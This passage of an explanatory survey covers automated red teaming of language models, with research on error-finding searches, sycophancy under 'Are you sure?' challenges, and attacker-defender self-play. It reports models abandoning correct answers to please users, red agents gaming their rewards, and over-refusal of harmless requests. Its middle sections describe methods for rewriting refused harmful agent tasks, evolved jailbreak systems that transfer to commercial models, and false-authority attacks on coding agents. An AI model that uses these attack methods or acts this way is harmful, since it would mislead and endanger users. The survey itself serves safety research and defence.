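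4. For each source error, the program finds the 50 paragraphs closest to it in meaning. It draws the next 40 paragraphs at random from this pool.
5. It stops following a source error if the model gets less than half of the questions wrong, on average, in the paragraphs it led to.

Twenty rounds take 20 × 40 × 25 = 20,000 questions. With GPT-4o as the target, writing the questions cost about $33 and answering them $8.

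The method found 40.7 times as many errors as automated capability discovery when each was allowed 20,000 calls to the target model. But it counted paragraphs on which the model got most questions wrong, while automated capability discovery counted failed tasks, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much ignorance each method uncovered.

The comparison with AutoBencher, an earlier program that builds difficult benchmarks from Wikipedia pages, is fairer because both methods used 2,000 questions. On average, the target models got 38% of the questions from stochastic error ascent wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's. The search rule seems to account for much of the method's success. When Song and colleagues chose paragraphs at random instead, the overall error rate barely rose as the search went on. The search deliberately steers towards paragraphs the models find difficult, so the 38% doesn't estimate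 how often they are wrong about Wikipedia in general.

To check the answers, five students compared 1,000 questions with the paragraphs they came from. In every case, the answer appeared in the paragraph and agreed with it. This check rules out many mistakes by GPT-4o, but not mistakes in Wikipedia. It could also miss questions that make sense only alongside the paragraph, such as "In which year did the club win its second title?", which doesn't name the club.

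### Building on failures without getting stuck

A search that follows past errors can spend its whole budget on one weak area. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, deal with this by arranging the test questions in a tree, in which each new question builds on an earlier one. Some follow-ups move to a new topic, while others make a small change to the original, such as a different name or attribute. To decide which question to build on next, the program gives each candidate a score:

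Score = F/n + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of follow-ups the program has tried from this question, F is how many of them the target failed, and N is the number tried from the question one step up the tree. β sets how much the program favours questions it has rarely tried.

Suppose N is 12 and β is 1. Question A has had 10 follow-ups, of which the target failed 6, so it scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10. Question B has had only 2, of which the target failed 1, so it scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61. The program builds on B even though A has the higher failure rate, because two follow-ups are too few to judge B by. If B's next few follow-ups produce no failures, its score will drop and the program will return to A.

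Starting from five benchmarks, the search produced questions that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got wrong 71% to 90% of the time. The rate was 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier method for finding weaknesses, and 35% to 46% for PAIR. PAIR is a less useful baseline because its designers built it to get round safety rules. Each test case cost less than 10 cents on average.

Huang and colleagues try to make their reference answers correct by letting the question writer search the web and run code. GPT-5.2 then compares the target's answer with the reference. The program also groups the failures and contrasts those at the edge of each group with similar questions that the target got right, which helps to show where a weakness ends. For instance, a model might fail at dates in general or only at dates before a calendar reform, and the two weaknesses would need different repairs.

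Several other searches also beat random questioning. Active search in *ProEval* (2026) found a first failure in maths within 8 questions, while random methods took 11 to 27. *ProEval* also warns that the model writing the "harder" problems may make mistakes, which could affect the reported failure rates. In assistants that answer questions about meetings, *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) found 2.5 times as many failures as random questioning did. Reference answers are easier to establish for these questions because the transcript records what people said.

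In *LivingArena* (2026), language models look for gaps in each other's knowledge. After exposing one failure in a subject, GPT-5.5 exposed another with 14 of 25 further questions on the same subject (56%, 95% interval 37% to 73%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview with 4 of 20 (20%, 95% interval 8% to 42%). The samples are small, so they are weak evidence about which model is the better questioner.

### Filling the gaps that red finds

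Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the failures that ProbeLLM had found. Both improved on a set of error-prone questions, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed stable. The gains grew until the training set reached 150 to 200 examples, after which performance fell slightly, perhaps because many of the examples repeated the same few weaknesses.

Two related methods choose what to teach more carefully. *Programming with Data* (2026) identifies the concept behind each error. If the model has confused two similar concepts, the program writes examples that contrast them. It also mixes in older material on other subjects, so the repair covers more than the latest failures. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) uses a language model to remove unreliable cases before any repair, which guards against faulty questions like those that limited R-Zero.

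In these systems, a challenge leads to a better source, which is the first part of challenge-based acquisition. But red already has the answers or can look them up. An elicitor that has the right answer has little reason to teach it to the source and then ask for it back. Teaching the source is still worthwhile if other people will use the source, or if the source can apply what it learned to new questions. The elicitor in Leu and Abbass's proposal has a harder task because it seeks knowledge it doesn't have. It must challenge the source without supplying the answer, as the engineer did with the technician.

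### Answers that change under pressure

The simplest challenge is to ask "Are you sure?" This can lead a language model to correct a mistake or to abandon a right answer. Researchers often treat such changes as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. For example, *FIGS* (2026) describes a test called SycEval, which rebuts a model's answers at four strengths, from plain contradiction to an invented citation. SycEval reports changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately, but counts both in its overall rate of sycophancy. An elicitor wants the model to correct as many mistakes as possible while abandoning as few right answers as possible.

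Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the program replied that it didn't think the answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. It gave no reason. The effect on accuracy depends on three numbers:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected, and k is the share of right answers that it abandoned. Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) before its final answer, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Its accuracy therefore rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by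 1.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

A challenge therefore helps only when a is below c / (c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with the longer replies. A source that is usually right has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose, so the same challenge can improve a weak source and make a strong one worse, even if c and k are the same for both.

Red can't reliably use the source's confidence to decide which answers to leave alone. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. An apology isn't a reliable sign that the answer has changed, either. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, began 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

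Results were much worse on questions that depend on recalling a fact. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, and it got 119 (59.5%) right. Tran then continued the same conversations with different second messages.

| Second message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
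| Says the answer is wrong, with no alternative | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

The bare challenge halved the model's accuracy. The model corrected 12 of its 81 wrong answers (15%) but changed 71 of its 119 right answers (60%) to wrong ones. By Lee's rule, a challenge with these rates would help only a source that was right less than 20% of the time.

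The difference between the two studies may come partly from the questions. More reasoning can fix a calculation error, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Tran also asked for short answers, which left little room for reasoning, and used a different model, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

Stronger reasoning doesn't remove the problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, while making a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reversed correct judgements in 18% of trials with false counter-claims.

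Tran also tried to correct the 81 errors that remained after the request to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a fresh conversation corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. In a more realistic test on four models, the program supplied one sentence from documents related to the question. The best-ranked sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, but the best-ranked one without it corrected only 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also overturned up to 70% of the answers that had been right.

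Showing the source only evidence that contains the right answer reduced the damage in Tran's test, but red can do this only if it already has the answer. A filter without access to the answer repaired few errors.

Making the source less likely to change its answers when challenged also has a drawback. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it giving in to challenges when it had to answer without reasoning. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to 0, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy didn't change.

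An elicitor who doesn't know the answer should therefore keep both the original and revised versions, and ask for evidence that someone can check. In the pump example, the technician's new explanation deserves more trust because it fits the maintenance records, including the two failures in March. If the engineer had only asked "Are you sure?", the technician might have replaced one guess with another.

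## Language models that attack and train other language models

A challenge can test a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. Developers want to find out in advance whether a model will insult a user, reveal private data or delete someone's files. Since 2022, researchers have used language models as the red agents in such tests, and more recently they have trained red and blue agents together.

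### Half a million questions for a chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. People had mostly written such tests by hand, which limited their number and variety. The new method had three stages:

1. A red model, also Gopher, writes a question.
2. The chatbot answers it.
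3. A classifier, here a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language, estimates the probability that the reply is offensive.

In the simplest version, the researchers gave the red model the start of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. It wrote 500,000 different questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%). Only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, so ordinary users could have triggered some of the same failures.

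Three other versions used these failures to write harder questions. One showed the red model some of the successful questions as examples, and another trained it to imitate them. The third used reinforcement learning, rewarding the red model when its questions drew offensive replies. It also penalized the model for moving too far from its original way of writing, to keep the questions varied. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it.

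No version of the red model wrote both the most varied and the most difficult questions. With a stronger penalty, the model's questions were about as varied and difficult as those of paid human attackers.

The same method can look for other harms if the third stage checks for something else. A text search found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. Of 100,000 replies to questions about phone numbers, 3,206 contained a phone number, and some of these gave a real helpline's number in the wrong context.

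Perez and colleagues suggested repairs but left others to carry them out. For example, they traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which a developer could delete. They also proposed training the red model and its target together.

### Learning from an agent's refusals

A language model working as an agent can do harm through its actions, such as emailing a password to a stranger. The cause may be a malicious user or something the agent reads, such as a web page with hidden instructions. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests for a range of harms and for different ways each one can come about.

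A model reads the list of the agent's tools, names six specific harms in each category of risk, and then writes five tests for each harm. Because it can see its earlier tests, it can look for a new sequence of actions or a new source of danger. For 16 simulated agents with four categories each, this produced 1,920 tests. Each set of 30 tests covered 28.4 different sequences of actions on average, compared with 18.3 when the model couldn't see its earlier tests.

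An existing benchmark covered 5.8 sequences per set with only 429 tests, or about 6.7 tests per set. When Zhou and colleagues cut their own collection to the same size, it covered 6.6 sequences per set. Most of its apparent advantage over the benchmark therefore comes from having more tests, although being able to write more tests for any agent is useful in itself.

Agents often refuse these first tests because the harm is obvious. A red model then gets three attempts to rewrite each refused test while keeping the same intended harm. The table shows the share of refused tests that succeeded after rewriting, with DeepSeek-R1 as the red model.

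| What red can see | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original test | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Its failed rewrites as well | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Its failed rewrites and what the agent did | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

The record of the agent's actions is a simple skill assessment. It shows whether the agent refused immediately or started the task and stopped when it noticed something. The red agent can then concentrate on that point.

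DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so running many tests with it is expensive. Zhou and colleagues used distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output. They had DeepSeek-R1 organise its reasoning under four headings: the aim of the test, why earlier attempts failed, what to try next and how to do it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,950 of DeepSeek-R1's successful attempts, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on both success and faithfulness to the original test, so the small model couldn't do well just by switching to a harm that was easier to elicit.

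The small model's success rate against GPT-5-mini rose from 25.9% to 49.7%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 50.3% with the same four headings but wrote nearly three times as much text. DeepSeek-R1 also kept an advantage on agents whose tools were completely new to the small model. All the agents ran at their lowest reasoning setting in simplified environments, so these rates are more useful for comparing the red models than for estimating how often the agents would fail in normal use.

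### Evolving the red system itself

People designed the procedure in *SIRAJ*, including its two steps and four headings. In *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), a program searches for a procedure instead. Each candidate is a complete red system, written as code that coordinates several calls to language models, and its fitness is its attack success rate.

1. The search starts with an archive of two systems designed by people, along with their scores.
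2. GPT-5 reads the archive and writes several new systems.
3. The program tries each one on a small set of harmful requests and keeps the best.
4. It tests the winner on a larger set, adds it to the archive and returns to step 2.

Within six generations, the search produced a system that succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama-2-7B, compared with 60% for the best earlier method. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is an easy target by current standards. However, systems that evolved against small open models also worked on larger commercial ones without adjustment, succeeding on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker could therefore develop attacks cheaply on a small model and then use them on a large one.

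The search depended heavily on its starting point. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two original systems, progress stopped after the second generation. The best system also drew on published research and included its own small evolutionary algorithm, which varied prompts much as the early military searches had varied raiding plans.

### Agents among other agents

*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) tests a model by using it to run 100 agents in a simulated society, with specialities such as finance, health and food. For each scenario, the program picks one or more agents at random, and a red model invents a task for them to do alone, together or in competition. Another model decides whose turn it is and assigns each agent beliefs and emotions. Several judge models then score each agent's reasoning, actions and replies from -2 to 2, and the lowest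 score counts. The red model uses a summary of each agent's weaknesses to help write the next scenario.

The researchers ran 100 scenarios for each combination of red model, target and method. They compared three conditions, in which the red model received no past scenarios, all of them, or all of them sorted into successes and failures. Feedback did not always help the red model. With DeepSeek-R1 as red and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the target, an agent behaved unsafely in 47% of scenarios without the history, 27% with the full history and 66% with the sorted history.

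The choice of red model also changed how the targets ranked. The paper concludes that the order of the four targets stayed the same, but its results support this only for the safest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in the largest share of scenarios when Amazon's Nova Lite wrote them and in the second-smallest share when DeepSeek-R1 did.

Scenarios with several agents always exposed more failures than those with one. The paper suggests that interaction may make agents less safe, but a scenario counts as a failure if any agent in it misbehaves, so adding agents would raise the failure rate even if interaction had no effect. If each agent independently has a 20% chance of misbehaving, a scenario with one agent fails 20% of the time, and one with three agents fails about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would have to compare failure rates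 per agent on similar tasks.

### Keeping the reason as well as the attack

Most red-teaming systems store the attacks that worked. If a stored attack fails after an update, developers can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack no longer fits the updated system. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead store explanations of why attacks worked. They targeted Claude Code and Codex, which let a language model edit files and run commands, and tested each system with three different models.

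1. One red agent states a hypothesis about why the target will fail, the condition that makes the failure possible, and an observation that would prove the hypothesis wrong.
2. A second agent designs an attack to test it.
3. The program runs the attack in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do real damage, and the benchmark's own judge decides whether it succeeded.
4. A third agent compares what the target did with the hypothesis and marks it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
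5. After every ten rounds, a critic looks for gaps, weak hypotheses and attacks that exploit the scoring.

The hypothesis comes before the attack because it is easy to invent a reason for a success afterwards. The program accepts an explanation when it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and meets this condition:

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

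Three confirmations in three tests give 4/5 = 0.8, which is enough. Three in five give 4/7 = 0.57, which is not enough, but a confirmation in a sixth test raises it to 5/8 = 0.63.

One accepted explanation is that the target treats a claim of ownership as proof of permission. A test could refute this explanation by showing that the target checks who the owner is. Eight tests confirmed it and none refuted it. The search produced 117 explanations in eight families. The largest family, false claims of authority, appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of benchmark, system and model.

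Mao and colleagues then allowed one attack on each of several new tasks. Attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search. Part of this lead came from stronger red models. When all the methods used the same red model against one of the targets, their method tied for first on one benchmark (70.0%), barely led on another (53.1% to 52.0%) and clearly led only on the third (33.9% to 23.2%).

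Removing from the loop the observation that would prove a hypothesis wrong lowered success on new tasks by 13.4 percentage points on average. In one setting, removing the critic lowered success on new tasks by 17.8 points, even though the success rate during the search hardly changed, going from 74.0% to 72.5%. A red agent's success rate during the search is therefore a poor guide to how much it has learned.

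The explanations also helped with repair because each identifies a condition to remove. Mao and colleagues wrote a patch for each family, such as a permission check before any privileged action. Together, the patches reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points, to about 35%, 14 points lower than with the best general-purpose filter. As with the repaired patrol boats, red did not search again for ways around the patches.

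### Training attacker and defender together

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that carries out the joint training Perez and colleagues had proposed. One model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles, which makes the method a form of coevolution.

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request and to make a harmless one look suspicious.
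2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
3. A judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. The program calculates a reward for each role, and training updates the shared model.

The harmless requests are essential. If every request were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything.

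#### The two rewards

The defender's reward has two main parts. It gains for a harmless reply and loses for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward from the game is the defender's with the sign reversed. If each part is worth one point, the possible outcomes are:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
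|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 + 1 = 2 | -2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | -1 − 1 = -2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 1 + 1 = 2 | -2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The attacker earns more reward when the defender refuses a harmless request than when it answers one, so it learns to look for excessive caution as well as harm. It earns an additional reward if the rewritten request matches the original in being harmful or harmless. Without this reward, it could drift away from the request it was given.

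Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler version of the game, in which a plain refusal always scores zero. If neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible request. Otherwise, the attacker would use a request that drew a harmful reply, and the defender would do better to refuse it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this state, and strategies in such games can keep cycling. "Safe" here means only that the judge scores the reply as safe.

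#### Safety gained and usefulness lost

Liu and colleagues trained five models. The table shows results on disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and ordinary conversation, both before and after training. The conversation score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4o's.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Conversation score |
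|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7 → 16.3 |

All five models became much safer, but between a fifth and a half of these attacks still worked. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95% for models with existing safety training, comes from undisguised harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where the failure rate fell from an already low 6.3% to 0.3%. The models also remained vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, perhaps because the training game lasts for only one exchange. One such method succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 76% of the time before training and 66% afterwards.

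The Llama models lost more usefulness than the Qwen models, which lost little. Measuring only safety can miss such losses. A rival method, LLM-LAT, almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but the model then answered only 0.4% of another set of harmless requests, down from 92.4%.

#### Against a defender trained on fixed attacks

Liu and colleagues tested whether the changing opponent helped by training other copies of Qwen2.5-14B only as defenders, against a fixed set of attacks. They trained each kind of defender with and without extra examples of ordinary conversation. HarmBench, in the third column, is a separate set of harmful requests.

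| Training | Disguised requests that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5 |
| Joint training | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and conversation | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5 |
| Joint training and conversation | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1 |

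The jointly trained defender was safer in both pairs, although it refused slightly more harmless requests. The defender trained on fixed attacks handled those attacks almost perfectly but did less well on new ones. This comparison is better evidence for coevolution than the earlier cybersecurity ones, because it used the same outside tests for both kinds of defender.

Adding the conversation examples restored the model's ability to chat but undid some of the safety gain, as the share of disguised requests that succeeded rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. Without those examples, joint training took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, because the model had to write new attacks during training.

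#### Later versions

Several later systems use separate models for the attacker and defender. *MAGIC* (2026) first teaches its attacker from examples, then trains the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, because the two have different aims. For instance, if the defender replies in gibberish, the attacker gains nothing, but the defender hasn't succeeded either.

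Attacks on the defender in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) succeeded 11.62% of the time on average, compared with 19.92% for the best earlier method, which also used coevolution. The tests included two attack methods from which the system had drawn skills for training and only one outside method that it had not used, so the average is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends joint training from chatbots to agents.

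*CHASE* (2026) shows why the attacker's success rate is hard to interpret during joint training. The rate rose from 51% to 76% over three cycles, but the successful attacks became much less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The higher success rate did not mean that the defender was getting worse, because the defender had forced the attacker to make more attempts and accept weaker results.

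### When red repeats one attack

The red model that kept asking about invisibility was doing what its reward encouraged. Suppose one type of question makes a chatbot fail 50% of the time, and nine other types each make it fail 30% of the time. If the red model asks 100 questions of the first type, it gets 50 failures on average. If it asks ten of each type, it gets only 32 (5 from the first type and 27 from the others). A reward that scores each question separately favours the first strategy, even though the second would show a developer ten weaknesses instead of one.

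A similar drift can happen within a conversation. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), red models tended to abandon topics where attacks rarely worked and move to easier ones. A developer could mistake the resulting lack of failures on the abandoned topics for evidence of safety.

Joint training discourages repetition because an attack stops working once the defender learns to block it. Liu and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker ended up using a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in joint training. The attacker with the fixed opponent also became less faithful to its instructions, and only about 60% of its rewritten requests kept the original intent.

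Other systems reward variety directly. Yuan and colleagues tried a version of their search that scores a successful attack by how much its meaning differs from the most similar earlier successes. With this scoring, the attacks kept spreading into new areas over the generations. In the ordinary version, the designs of the red systems became repetitive, with two techniques appearing in every new system over ten generations and a third in eight of them. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the designer model keeps drawing on the published research it learned from, so a search can produce varied attacks and still miss the kinds that nobody has written about.

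### When the judge is wrong

A person can't read half a million replies, so researchers usually use a model to identify which attacks succeeded. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier rated a reply 98.7% likely to be toxic, although it only explained politely that cats can't be friends with humans. The paper reports that none of its human participants could get a reply that scored above 50%, and presents this as a strength of automated red teaming. Some of the automated method's advantage may have come from finding the classifier's mistakes, which a person looking for toxic replies would have no reason to do.

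Yuan and colleagues measured such errors by asking five people to assess 200 replies. The judge agreed with the majority 88.5% of the time. From the rates they published, it is possible to work out the counts:

| | People saw a success | People saw a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge saw a success | 138 | 13 |
| Judge saw a failure | 10 | 39 |

The judge counted 151 successes and the people counted 148, so the judge's errors almost cancelled out in this sample. They wouldn't cancel out against a strong target, because the judge wrongly passed 13 of the 52 failures, or 25%. If an attack truly succeeded in 50 of 1,000 attempts and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would report about 47 of the real successes and 238 false ones, for an apparent success rate of 28% instead of 5%. The judge's error rate on failures would probably be lower in this case, because a strong target would mostly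 give plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. But a search also favours whatever the judge passes, which pushes the error rate up.

Missed harms are harder to notice because people usually check only the replies that the judge flags. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for flagging a reply, which catches more real harms but produces more false alarms for people to review.

In joint training, the judge's mistakes also affect what the defender learns. If the judge passes a harmful reply, the defender earns a reward for giving it and the attacker loses points for eliciting it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one model again with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, while still using WildGuard for many of the tests. This model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the version trained with WildGuard. Its results therefore did not come merely from using the same judge for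 training and testing, although two judges can still make the same mistakes.

A program can sometimes check the outcome of an agent's actions, for example whether a protected file has changed. Some of the benchmarks that Mao and colleagues used include such checks. These checks are more reliable than a model's judgment, but they detect only the harms that someone thought to define, and a match may still need interpretation. When Perez and colleagues searched the chatbot's replies for US social security numbers, they found 32 that also appeared in its training data. All but one appeared to be fake, such as 123-45-6789.

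## How the method compares with benchmarks and with current red teaming of AI systems

A benchmark score and an attack success rate can both appear as a percentage of failures, but they measure different things. A benchmark estimates how often a system fails on average over a fixed set of inputs. A red agent looks for the inputs on which failure is worst. If f(x) is the chance that blue fails on input x, and a benchmark has n items, x₁ to xₙ, then:

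Benchmark failure rate = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

Red agent's goal = the largest f(x) among all the inputs that red could try

If some failures do more harm than others, red can weight f(x) by the harm.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a chatbot fails on one input in 10,000. A tester who tries 300 random inputs has a 97% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of seeing no failure. If the chatbot receives a million messages a day, it will still fail on about 100 of them.

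After 300 tests with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, as long as the inputs are a random sample of what users will send. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 tests would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For other numbers of tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Random tests, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a failure that affects 1 input in 10,000 |
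|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

A search that finds nothing gives no such limit, because red doesn't choose its inputs at random. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Quartz, the company said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours red teaming the models without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Such a technique was therefore hard for those testers to find, but nobody can use their hours to calculate the probability that none exists. For example, a team that wrote only in English could have missed a technique that works in Zulu.

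Repeating an automated search helps estimate how likely that search is to succeed. If 300 independent runs all fail, another run with the same budget probably has less than a 1% chance of success. This limit doesn't apply to other attackers, which may do better.

As in the Wikipedia study, how often a search finds failures is a poor estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives a similar warning about some of its benchmarks. OpenAI built them from difficult conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so error rates on these benchmarks don't represent average use.

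The worst case matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in attacking AI models, reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than this, and one who repeats the same bad idea will do worse. OpenAI therefore measures the effect of repeated attempts directly for some attacks, counting the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

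### How a fixed test wears out

A benchmark can also stop being informative as systems improve. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the best models from one another or from their successors.

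Safety tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions to take over an agent, because recent models already scored at or near the maximum.

A red agent can write harder tests as the blue agent improves, but scores from different years are then hard to compare. Storing the attacks in a fixed set only partly solves this problem. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on stored jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat OpenAI's older models, and the older models did worse. Any set collected this way favours the newer model, because the attacks were selected for working on its predecessors. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps to show whether GPT-6 Astra had only learned the style of its training attacks, but it doesn't remove the newer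 model's advantage.

Red teaming and benchmarks are most useful together. Red finds a failure, and a benchmark then checks that it doesn't return. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier periods. Gray Swan uses public contests to collect attacks for its benchmarks, and it keeps the benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data.

### How developers test their models now

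The people who red team a large AI model before release usually include the developer's staff, hired specialists and government testers. Microsoft has also set up an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts, which *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents as a way to identify new risks. Members of the public take part through contests, such as the one Gray Swan relaunched in October 2026, which offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to break leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

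AI developers now use automated search for much of their red teaming. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single processor, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. It planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest each reported jailbreak.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of the model's knowledge of biology and its safeguards against misuse, and gives an unusually clear timeline. The testers received several versions of the model, including one with all its biological safeguards removed and one that lacked only the separate programs that screen for dangerous biology.

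| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gains access |
| October 30 | It sends OpenAI its first findings |
| November 6 | It receives updated versions |
| November 13 | It sends its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |

The main finding was that the version without the screening programs rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused such requests in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the fault was in a second line of defence. The retest used the same task, so it is weak evidence of how the updated version would respond to other requests.

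Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it could do if they failed, but the results don't describe the public product. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes a warning about this limit because the institute switched off the safeguards against hacking.

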